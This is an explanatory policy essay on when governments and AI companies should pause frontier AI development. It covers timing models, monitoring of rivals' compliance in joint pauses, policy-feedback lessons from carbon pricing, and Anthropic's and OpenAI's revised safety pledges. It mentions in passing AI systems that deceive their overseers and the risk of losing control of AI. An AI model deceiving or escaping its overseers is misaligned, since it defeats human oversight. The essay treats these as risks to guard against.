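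The short life of chips also makes each idle year more expensive. An idle year uses up a fifth of the value of a chip that lasts five years, but only a thirtieth of the value of a power station that lasts thirty. ICICI Bank also finds that about 80 per cent of hyperscalers' bonds run for more than five years, so companies will still owe money for hardware they have already replaced.

The scope of a pause can therefore decide whether it survives. If it stops only training runs above a certain size, companies can keep earning money from their data centres and paying their lenders. A pause that also shut down existing models, or limited how much computing customers could buy, would put far more of the investment at risk and give companies a stronger reason to expect the government to back down.

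## When waiting to pause is reasonable, and how rivals change the terms

Putting off a pause is sometimes the right decision. A government can usually hold back AI development for only a limited time before rivals catch up or support runs out, so it has reason to choose the date carefully. But a government that is only procrastinating will give the same reasons for waiting.

### The case for pausing later

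One reason to wait is that the evidence of danger should become clearer. In the earlier example, a pause had a one-in-five chance of being worth 5 units and was otherwise worth −1, so a government that bound itself to pause would gain 0.2 on average. If it waits until it knows whether the models are dangerous, and pauses only if they are, it gains 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average. Even if delay makes the pause less valuable, waiting is still better as long as the late pause is worth more than 1 unit when the models are dangerous. It would not be worth that much if the first clear evidence of danger were the catastrophe itself.

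Safety research may also achieve more later. Researchers who want to learn how an AI system deceives its overseers need a system that can do so. And if a country can delay for only a year, it may want to save that year for the most dangerous stage.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom favours a late pause. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best strategy is to reach human-level general AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

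Bostrom's conclusion depends on his choice to consider only people who already exist, many of whom would die while waiting for the benefits of superintelligence. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be his says that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper's position accelerationist and, in present circumstances, abhorrent. A government that also cared about future generations would accept more delay, but it would still have to decide when to delay.

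### When a month of delay is worth more later

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates what a pause is worth at different dates. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. It measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of irreversibly losing control of AI if this has not already happened. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later hazards by the same proportion. If development resumes along the same path after a short pause, each month of pause reduces total hazard by

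v = mA − w

Here m is the knowledge gained in that month, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the hazard of keeping current models in use during the month. A month of pause is therefore worth more at a later date (2) than at an earlier one (1) if

m₂A₂ − w₂ > m₁A₁ − w₁

By the later date, some of the danger has already passed, so A is smaller, and the models in use are more dangerous, so w is larger. Pausing then is better only if safety research has become productive enough to outweigh both disadvantages.

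Gan takes the main numbers, which are judgements rather than measurements, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A month of pause at the start is worth (0.086 × 1.386) − 0.002 = 0.117. By about month 15, when capability is halfway up the model's scale, three-quarters of the hazard is still to come, but keeping current models running is over twenty times as dangerous as at the start. A month of pause would then be worth as much as at the start only if safety research had become about 1.9 times as productive. Even if research productivity were on course to triple by the end of the period, it would be only about 1.7 times its starting level by month 15.

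Waiting looks better if knowledge gained from early models stops working on later ones. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause during which the lab moves its research computing power to safety:

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Cut in risk if the pause starts at once (percentage points) | Cut in risk at the best start |
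|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Tripled | 100% | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Tripled | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Waiting helps noticeably only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge fades, and even then it gains only about three percentage points. But the best start date depends heavily on how fast AI develops. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the same economist, lengthening the development period from 18 to 36 months moves the best start for a one-sided pause from month 0 to month 14.8. Someone who expects slower progress therefore has a much stronger case for waiting.

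A legal limit on risk can also rule out an early pause. Suppose the government caps the hazard at 0.15 a month, research productivity triples and half of early knowledge fades. A 12-month pause then keeps the hazard under the cap only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the pause starts earlier, too little of what researchers learn will still protect the final models. If it starts later, the hazard will already have exceeded the cap.

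Waiting makes some promises harder to keep. Gan considers a government that promises to hold the hazard below about 0.05 a month and to delay development by at most a year. Even if a lab spent all its computing power on safety throughout the 30 months this allows, safety research would have to be at least 57 per cent as productive as assumed to keep the promise. If the lab spent only its usual 5 per cent on safety for the first year, that minimum would rise to about 77 per cent. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a government that waits must rely on a more optimistic guess.

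### How to tell deferral from procrastination

A government with a good reason to wait can say in advance what it is waiting for. If it expects better safety methods, it can name a result that would show they are available, and a level of AI capability at which it will pause even if they are not. A government that says only that it is too early to pause gives others no way to tell when it should.

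How a government revises its pause date can also help show whether waiting is reasonable. New information can justify a postponement, but it should sometimes bring the date forward too. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, the chance of five postponements in a row would be 1 in 32. The naive government that put off its pause every year as costs rose could have foreseen each postponement, so it was not responding to new information.

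In Gan's scenario, a pause with the usual safety spending stops reducing risk if it starts after month 15.9. If a government planned a pause for month 12 and postponed it just once, by four months, the pause would increase risk.

The third check is whether the government uses the waiting time to prepare. It could train inspectors, agree with companies on what counts as a prohibited training run, and fund the research it says will make a later pause more useful. Preparation costs money now, so a present-biased government will be inclined to put it off too.

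A government could pass all three checks and still be wrong to wait, for example if it sets the capability threshold too high. It could also fail one for a good reason, such as a run of reassuring news. The checks are most informative together. A government that fails all three, because it never named a trigger, has moved the date repeatedly and has trained no inspectors, is probably procrastinating.

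### How long a joint pause can last

A country that wants to keep its lead can pause alone only until its rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the rival starts six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from learning from the leader. The rival has less to learn as the gap closes, so the leader can pause for up to 12 months before the rival catches up.

A joint pause can last longer because neither country advances, but cheating gets easier over time. In the model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. If the follower secretly resumes development on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it starts cheating at month 12, it needs 8.6 months, and at month 24 it needs 5.7. So the longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover a breach and respond, even though the visible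 gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

The payoffs given earlier determine how long the countries can sustain a pause. Each country gets 2.5 for pausing together, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for racing. A cheat also gets 1.0 if the other country restarts in time, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. As the time available to catch a cheat shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to maintain that chance. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together rather than racing, and it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the assumed cost of monitoring, the countries reach this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when catching up takes 6.9 months.

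That figure depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would keep pausing |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months after a breach comes to light | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
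| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |

The payoffs also assume smaller catastrophe risks than the AI Futures Project's scenario does. With the scenario's own risks, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4. The model is therefore better evidence that joint pauses become harder to sustain than for any particular date.

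It also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In the main scenario, a leader that kept pausing for the full 36 months despite a breach would lose its lead but still reach the final level of AI first after restarting. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

The benefits of pausing are just as uncertain. A 24-month joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it cannot, the pause cuts the chance only from 99 to 79 per cent. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China agree in 2029 to a pause from 2035 to 2040. Sustaining a pause that long would require cheaper monitoring or other terms much better than those in the main example.

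### When competing companies would slow down by themselves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. Each company chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety improves at a fixed rate. A disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety does.

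Suppose a company's profits grow by 20 per cent a year if it races, but its rival's racing takes 10 percentage points off that growth. Safety improves at half the speed of a racing company. If both pace, each gives up half of the 10 per cent growth it would get if both raced, or 5 per cent a year. If a company paces while its rival races, it gives up half of its own 20 per cent, or 10 per cent a year. These two figures determine which outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its strategy alone. They apply to the effective hazard, a constant annual risk of disaster that would make racing worth the same to the companies as the actual, possibly rising, risk:

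- Below 5 per cent, racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. If the companies also discount the future steeply enough, racing is the only equilibrium.
- Between 5 and 10 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 10 per cent, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing whatever the rival does is not.

In the middle range, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, much as it did with building data centres in the previous section. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If safety improved at 90 per cent of racing speed, the two thresholds would fall to 1 and 2 per cent.

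Companies can lose their willingness to pause if they wait. Suppose two equally advanced companies face an annual risk of 7.5 per cent whenever they are ahead of safety, and discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, they would stop and let safety catch up only if this took less than about ten months. If they were further ahead, both would prefer to keep racing. At a discount rate of 15 per cent, they would wait for up to two years. A plan that relies on companies to restrain themselves later can therefore fail because by then they are too far ahead of safety to want to pause.

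Secrecy also makes pacing harder, because a company can build a lead with internal models before its rival notices. At a 30 per cent discount rate and an annual risk of 5.5 per cent, joint pacing fails if companies can hide their progress for more than about five months, but if the annual risk is 7.5 per cent instead, it still works when progress stays hidden for more than two and a half years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

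The companies in this model care about disaster only because it would end their profits. Society would lose much more, so it could want the companies to slow down at levels of risk where they would choose to race.

### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a country would do better to keep racing toward superintelligence depends on how bad it thinks losing control would be. The paper is replying to critics of a moratorium, who often argue that every country would do better to keep racing. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

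In their model, two countries each decide once whether to race or pause. A racing country moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. Let C be the cost of losing control, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely. Suppose the countries are equally capable and the loser of the race gets nothing. With little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas give these results:

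- If C is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each country will pause if it expects the other to.
- If C is above 8.9, each country pauses whatever the other does.

When uncertainty about the technology doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing gives a less reliable advantage.

A large lead can prevent a joint pause. If the leader would win 88 per cent of races in which both countries made the same choice, it would pause whatever its rival did once C exceeded about 1.4. But the follower would race against a paused leader unless C exceeded about 3.6. So at a C of 2, the leader would pause and the follower would try to overtake it.

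A "moratorium" in this model is closer to a slow and perfectly safe race than to a ban, because one country still wins superintelligence after both pause. Each country chooses only once, so neither can promise to pause and then change its mind. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that election cycles could lead a ruling party to put short-term decisions ahead of its country's long-term interest.

They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing public statements by AI researchers, opinion polls, international summits and new government safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how governments value C relative to winning, which the result depends on.

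### Whether an early pause makes a later one more likely

Some governments might hold a short pause before AI becomes very dangerous, as practice for a longer one. Inspectors would learn what they need to check, and governments would find out how quickly they could detect a breach and restart. Even small improvements in these times could make a longer pause supportable. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, cutting the restart time from two months to one extends the supportable length of a joint pause from 10.9 to 14.8 months.

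An early pause could also set a useful precedent. When racing and pacing are both equilibria and both sides keep one pause, each has reason to expect the other to keep the next. But if companies still think the risk is low enough to make racing their best choice, a voluntary pause will probably collapse and lead them to expect a race.

The main objection to an early pause is that it uses up time and public support that a later one will need. A three-month one-sided pause uses a quarter of the 12 months the leader has before its rival catches up. Voters who lose out from the pause and see no disaster may conclude that it was unnecessary and be less willing to support another. Gan also finds that, for a single pause followed by the same development path, the length that reduces risk most is either zero or the longest the country can sustain. The case for a short early pause therefore depends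 on what it teaches governments or how it changes rivals' expectations, as well as on the risk it removes directly.

Computing power left unused during a pause is another concern, because it could let developers advance very quickly once the pause ended. In Gan's scenario, this can help, because a lab that moves faster spends less time with dangerous models before reaching the end of the period. Even if researchers learn nothing, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, while one that starts after month 12.8 raises it. But this assumes that each advance in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If rapid advances are more dangerous, catching up after an early pause could add to the risk.

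A joint pause of a few weeks, with inspections and a fixed end date, would use up little of either country's lead and would test the procedures that a longer pause needs. No pair of rival countries has yet tried one, so the argument rests on models and on analogies with other policies. The effect of a pause also depends on how developers use the idle computing power. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows more than four times as fast when they move it to safety research as when they devote all their computing power to serving customers.

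## How policies create supporters and opponents who decide whether they last

After a government writes a pause into law, it still has to keep the law in force until the pause ends. Opponents can try again to overturn it after every election, and their chances depend partly on the supporters and opponents the law itself has created, a process political scientists call policy feedback. AI safety rules start at a disadvantage because they impose costs on a few rich, easily identified companies to protect a large number of people who may never learn that they were protected.

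### How a policy builds support

Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) argues that policies shape later politics by giving people resources and incentives to act politically, and by giving them information that affects how they understand politics. In the simplest case, a law gives some group money, skills or legal rights. Its members discover a shared interest, and an organisation forms to represent them. Other people plan around the law by training staff, buying equipment or choosing a career. If someone later proposes repeal, an organised group stands to lose and many others would have to change their plans.

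As Congress expanded pensions for Union veterans of the Civil War, more veterans joined the Grand Army of the Republic, which then set up a committee in Washington to lobby for them. Social Security later gave older Americans more income and free time, and helped make them the most politically active age group in the country. Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) concludes from such research that ending a law is fundamentally different from passing one. Laws often pass in a burst of public attention, but a repeal has to overcome people who have organised to protect their benefits.

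Policy feedback is called reinforcing when a policy creates supporters who help it last, and undermining when it creates opponents or drives away early supporters. Grace Skogstad found that farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups at first backed the European Union's biofuels policy, but that some of them turned against it as its effects on land use and food prices became clearer. The EU then reduced its support for biofuels without ending it.

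Most government programmes survive their early years. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) cites an estimate that a US spending programme has a 1 per cent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, so about nine in ten would last the decade. The risk is higher when a later Congress has a different party make-up from the one that created the programme. Unlike many safety rules, though, a spending programme pays somebody from the start.

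### Why early costs and later benefits are a weak foundation

Suppose a safety rule costs ten AI developers $20 million a year each and prevents $300 million a year in harm, spread evenly over 100 million people. The rule is worth having because the harm it prevents exceeds its total cost of $200 million a year. But each developer has $20 million a year at stake, compared with $3 for each member of the public. A developer can hire lobbyists and lawyers for as long as the rule lasts, while a citizen would lose more than $3 by spending an hour on it. If the harm would not occur for ten years, the public will also have received no benefit when legislators introduce the first repeal bill.

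Patashnik and Zelizer describe the same difficulty in reforms that take a privilege from an organised industry for the benefit of everyone. Once enthusiasm for the campaign fades, ordinary citizens lose interest and the industry prepares for the next political fight. Some of these reforms have lasted, including the Clean Air Act and the deregulation of US airlines. Those that last usually changed institutions in favour of the general public or paid service providers, who then had a reason to defend them. In the example, if $50 million of the developers' $200 million went to five auditing firms, each firm would have $10 million a year at stake in the rule, half as much as a developer.

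Even a generous programme can be politically weak if its benefits arrive late. Social Security's payroll tax began in 1937, but the original law delayed retirement pensions until 1942. A rival programme of means-tested assistance was already paying people and became more popular. In 1939 Congress brought the first pensions forward to 1940, made them larger and extended them to surviving dependants. A deferred pause is politically more vulnerable than Social Security was in 1937, because the companies that will lose from it know who they are as soon as it is announced, and nobody gains from it until it begins.

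A policy's beneficiaries also have to believe that they will gain from it. In 1988 Congress added prescription drug cover to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and charged richer pensioners up to $800 extra for it. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who had the most to gain, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

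Reformers can also weaken their opponents. Eric Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that reforms last when they break up the old arrangement between an industry and its regulators. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the board that had protected them from competition. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but left in place the procedures lobbyists had used to obtain them, and the loopholes came back.

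### Australia and Canada: carbon prices that voters could see

Carbon prices are a fair test of these ideas because, like a pause, they impose costs now to prevent harm later. Australia introduced one in July 2012, at A$23 a tonne. Parliament of Australia's *The Clean Energy Package and the impact of its proposed repeal* lists 348 organisations that might have had to pay it. The government tried to limit opposition by giving out free permits worth A$9.2 billion over three years, mainly to exporters such as steel and aluminium makers. It compensated households with lower income tax, direct payments and higher pensions.

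According to Frank Jotzo, an economist at the Australian National University, a large majority of households were better off under Australia's carbon price and the compensation that came with it, but a majority thought they were worse off. They could see the cost more easily than the compensation. Jotzo later estimated that the carbon price had raised household electricity prices by about 10 per cent on average. Legal Planet's *Australia's repeal of its carbon tax* (2014) argues that the tax was an easy target because opponents could connect it to energy bills.

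The conservative Coalition won the 2013 election on a promise to abolish the carbon price. It also promised to keep the tax cuts and pension increases that compensated households for the price, so those households had no reason to defend it. *Up and down with climate politics 2013–2016* (Crowley, 2017) describes repeal as the new government's first order of business. The Senate rejected the main repeal bills in March 2014 but passed them that July, after newly elected senators had taken their seats.

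The package also created the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public investor with A$10 billion. By August 2013 its investments had attracted A$1.55 billion of private money, which gave it business partners who stood to lose if it closed. The Senate refused to abolish it, and it outlived the carbon price. Having these partners may have helped, but the corporation's survival also depended on a small party that happened to hold decisive votes.

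Canada tried to make the benefit harder to overlook. Its federal charge on fuel began in 2019, and the government returned most of the money to households. About 80 per cent of them received more than they paid. The rebate would end if the charge did, so most households had a financial reason to keep both.

Canada's carbon rebates won few new supporters for carbon pricing. *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing*, from the 2035 Initiative, draws on a survey that questioned the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020. Just after the first rebates, only 55 per cent of respondents in Ontario correctly believed they had received one. On average, respondents there estimated the rebate at C$149, when it was C$217. By the end of the survey, support for carbon pricing in Ontario was within two percentage points of its starting level. In Saskatchewan it had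 risen by five points, but only to 32 per cent.

Telling people the size of their rebate did not make them more favourable to carbon pricing either. The researchers showed half of the respondents in these two provinces a mock tax return with their household's actual rebate. These people raised their estimates of the rebate, but they were more likely than the others to think that it did not cover what they paid. Conservative supporters accounted for most of this difference. Partisan loyalty seems to have shaped how people interpreted the figure, which is a problem for any plan to win support with payments.

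The way the government paid the rebate may have made matters worse. Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada's *Post-Mortem on the Loss of the Carbon Rebate* says that the rebate was hidden in annual tax forms until 2021, and that the quarterly payments that followed were unclearly labelled. The campaign group favoured the policy, so it has reason to blame the presentation. In Switzerland, though, the public knew even less. Only 12 per cent of respondents in a 2019 survey knew that carbon tax revenue went back to the public, yet the tax had already lasted more than ten years.

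By January 2024, 64 per cent of Canadians with an opinion told the pollster Abacus that carbon pricing was a big reason for rising prices. "Axe the tax" became a rallying cry before the 2025 election, DW's *How not to sell a climate policy* (2025) reports. The Liberal government, whose party had introduced the consumer charge, ended it on 1 April. It set the rate to zero through regulations but kept the carbon price for industry, according to EY's *Canada is eliminating consumer carbon tax* (2025). Canadian Accountant reports that several former allies had publicly abandoned the charge by then.

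The Carnegie Endowment compared the two backlashes in 2025 and found that political elites led both and stirred up public discontent. This makes the outcome less automatic than the costs and benefits alone would suggest, because an opposition party still has to decide to campaign on a visible early cost.

### American tax credits and European permits

The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 used payments where Australia and Canada had used charges. It offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars, batteries and the factories that make them, and most of the investment companies then announced was in Republican-held districts. This was close to what one would recommend based on feedback theory. Stuart Kasdin's research, which he discussed with the Niskanen Center think tank, also suggests that American programmes survive better if they work through the tax code.

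In 2025, about twenty Republicans in the House of Representatives publicly defended the energy credits. That July, their party cut the credits back in a budget bill, and only two House Republicans voted against it. Congress ended the credit for electric cars within three months and set short deadlines for new wind and solar projects, but let credits for nuclear power and battery storage run much longer. Local investment may have saved some credits, but it did not outweigh loyalty to a bill that contained the party's main tax cuts.

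The Act had two weaknesses that Patashnik and Zelizer had identified in earlier laws. It passed without any Republican votes, so the next Republican majority had no stake in it. It was also less than three years old, and many of the factories were unfinished, so they had few employees to defend them.

The EU's emissions trading system, which requires power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne they emit, has lasted since 2005. At first, governments gave most permits away, and power companies made large profits by charging customers for permits they had received free. Permit prices fell almost to zero in 2007 and were low again for much of the 2010s. The EU responded by withdrawing surplus permits and tightening the limit on emissions. By then, companies had made plans based on the system and governments were earning money by selling permits.

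| Policy | Who gained | How visibly | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's carbon price | Most households; exporters with free permits | Most households thought they had lost | Repealed in 2014, after two years |
| Canada's consumer charge | About 80 per cent of households | Many did not know they had received a rebate | Ended in 2025, after six years |
| US energy tax credits | Manufacturers, energy companies, car buyers | Clearly to companies | Cut back in 2025, after three years |
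| EU emissions trading | Companies with free permits; governments selling permits | Clearly to companies, barely to households | Tightened several times since 2005 |

Feedback only partly explains why the European system has lasted. Repealing an EU law takes the agreement of many governments, whereas a new majority can undo a national law in months. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also contrasts Australia's bitter dispute with the broad political support that made European carbon taxes credible. Sweden has had a carbon tax since 1991 and has gradually raised it. Four cases are too few to show which of these advantages mattered most.

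A cost to industry seems politically safer than the same cost on a household bill. Canada kept its industrial carbon price when it dropped the consumer charge. The EU agreed in late 2025 to postpone a second emissions trading system, for heating and road fuels, from 2027 to 2028. Patashnik's *Limiting Policy Backlash* includes greater use of taxes that people barely notice among several strategies for protecting a reform. This may work, but voters who cannot see what a policy costs are less able to judge it.

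### Who gains from continued AI development

AI development already has organised supporters, which a safety rule would need years to acquire. Developers, chip makers, cloud companies, construction firms and lenders have committed trillions of dollars to it and would all lose money if it slowed. Some local governments would too. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, gets a large share of its tax revenue from them. Public policy has helped create this coalition, since many US states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax and companies have built with that exemption in mind. Public policy has also created opponents, such as the residents who voted in 2026 to restrict data centres.

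Specialist AI companies started lobbying only recently. OpenAI disclosed spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic disclosed $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, disclosed about $24 million. Each of the two AI super PAC networks spent more than twice Meta's total on the 2026 elections.

These companies do not always want the same policies. In 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed tighter limits on exports to China, while Anthropic supported them. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws, but in September Anthropic endorsed a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A company that already follows a rule gains when its competitors have to follow it too. Anthropic argued that without such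 a law, companies that disclosed their practices could lose ground to rivals that did not.

The best evidence so far of supporters defending AI laws comes from a 2025 fight over state laws. The House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the same budget bill that cut the clean energy credits. Forty state attorneys general, seventeen Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians objected. Tennessee had recently protected musicians' voices against imitation by AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

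State officials were defending their own powers, and the musicians were defending a right they could already use. Very few people were defending rules against catastrophic accidents, partly because states had passed hardly any. The episode is therefore encouraging for AI rules in general, but less so for a pause.

### Which AI rules would have defenders

Compulsory outside audits probably have the best chance of lasting. They create a profession with its own training and trade associations, and audit firms would lose income at once if Congress repealed the rule. Compulsory insurance would give insurers a similar stake. Lenders and large customers could also come to ask for an audit report or proof of insurance before signing a contract, and they might keep asking even if the law were repealed.

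Duties to publish safety plans create weaker support, mainly from researchers, journalists and companies that would publish anyway. But they place little burden on developers, so opponents have less to complain about. Protections for employees who report dangers give a small group a personal right that they can defend in court as well as in politics.

Government institutes have expert staff with an interest in continuing their work, but the staff may preserve the organisation without preserving its purpose. In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and gave it a mission centred on national security and competitiveness. Patashnik and Zelizer describe how the US housing department could not end residential segregation in the late 1960s and early 1970s, despite support from courts and campaigners, because it had too little independence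 to withstand a backlash. A separate commission on workplace discrimination had more independence and achieved more.

A pause or a limit on the size of training runs has the weakest political position of all. It stops a few companies from doing what they most want to do, and it pays nobody. Developers that have fallen behind might still support it because it would give them time to catch up, and businesses that build products on existing models might welcome a year without having to rebuild them. But the developers would turn against the pause once they had caught up, and neither group cares about the danger it is meant to reduce.

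Governments could improve these odds by starting part of the policy early. If inspections and audits became compulsory when parliament approved a deferred pause, inspectors and auditors would already be organised when the pause was due to begin. Funding safety research during the pause would add universities and laboratories to its supporters. Spreading this money too thinly would be a mistake. In the 1960s, the US Model Cities programme was meant to concentrate help on a dozen poor cities, but by the time it passed, 227 congressional districts were eligible for the same total sum. Each received too little to make the programme worth defending, and it ended a few years later.

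A short pause may not need many defenders once it has begun. Australia's government had just won an election on the issue, yet it still took eight months to get its repeal through parliament. A one-year pause would have been mostly over by then. Policy feedback matters more for permanent rules and in the years before a deferred pause begins. The method of repeal also matters. Canadian ministers could end the consumer charge by changing a rate, and a pause that a minister can lift by regulation would be just as easy to end.

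### When defenders protect the wrong thing

Feedback also makes bad policies last. The board that regulated US airlines before 1978 shielded established companies from competition, and passengers paid higher fares until Congress abolished it. An AI rule could gain supporters for the same reason. An audit that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05 per cent of revenue from a developer with revenue of $10 billion, but 25 per cent from one with revenue of $20 million. The large company may defend the audit because it keeps the small one out of the market.

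Exemptions can reduce this effect. California's law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But exempting small companies is safe only if they cannot build dangerous models, and a company with little revenue can still raise enough from investors to train a large model.

Auditors earn their fees whether or not an audit finds anything important, so they have reason to support more audits but little reason to support better ones. If developers choose and pay them, they also have reason to be lenient. Auditors could then keep a procedure in place long after AI systems had changed so much that it no longer detected the main dangers, and a government that tried to replace it would face opposition from the profession its own policy had created.

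Insurers have a stronger interest in whether a rule works, because they have to pay when an accident happens. But their interest extends only to the losses they cover, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. For dangers on that scale, people who profit from a rule can keep it in force, but someone who does not profit from it has to check that it still reduces the risk.

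## What AI companies did with their promises to pause

No law required AI companies to keep most of their promises to pause, so a company could rewrite a promise it found too demanding. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it withdrew a pledge to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Yet later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI halted or delayed valuable work, though no law required it.

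### Anthropic's pledge and its removal

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do and set safeguards for each level. If the company's models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

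An October 2024 revision widened this exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government.

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy set for that level of risk. It did not have to pause because those safeguards were ready. But eight days earlier, it had narrowed the policy's security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by some employees with access to the systems that process model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company kept its promise as amended, but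 outsiders could not tell whether the amendment corrected an unrealistic standard or made a deadline easier to meet.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone. It also argued that the world might become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued.

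Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, told *Time* that without firm thresholds, danger might build up gradually and never set off an alarm. Another weakness of the new condition is that the revised policy no longer requires a company to stop when its rivals are close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

Critics also quoted earlier writing by Holden Karnofsky, who helped popularise if-then commitments and now works at Anthropic, as evidence that companies were supposed to pause voluntarily. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such commitments to work by leading to regulation, and that he had generally discussed escape clauses too. He wrote that it would have been strange to emphasise a consensus that led to regulation if he had been hoping for a voluntary pause.

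He defends his own writing better than he defends Anthropic's original pledge. A company that makes a commitment in order to encourage regulation can still be telling the public what it will do in the meantime. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause, and its escape clause at the time did not cover an ordinary commercial race.

Of the four reasons for a broken promise, a change in the strategic situation best fits Anthropic's explanation. The pledge was most useful while it could still persuade competitors and governments to adopt similar rules. When they didn't, keeping it would have meant pausing alone. Anthropic may have reasonably expected more regulation by 2026, so some of this was new information, but it already knew in 2023 that rivals might not follow. Present bias could also have contributed, because the sacrifice of pausing was getting closer as models improved. Insincerity is harder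 to reconcile with the safeguards Anthropic adopted in 2025. Strictly speaking, the company never refused a pause that its rule required, because it changed the rule first.

### OpenAI's computing pledge and its clause about rivals

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote, over the next four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Although this was not a promise to pause, it required a similar sacrifice, because computing power used for long-term safety research would not be available for the next product.

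*Fortune* magazine reported in May 2024 that the team responsible for this research had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. The magazine cited people familiar with the team. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and said that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

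OpenAI's pledge of computing power was easy to postpone because it had no yearly schedule. The company could in theory have given the team nothing for three years, provided everything in the fourth, and kept its word. The pledge was for a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so the promised amount became a smaller part of the total as the company grew. OpenAI did not publish figures that would let outsiders check its progress.

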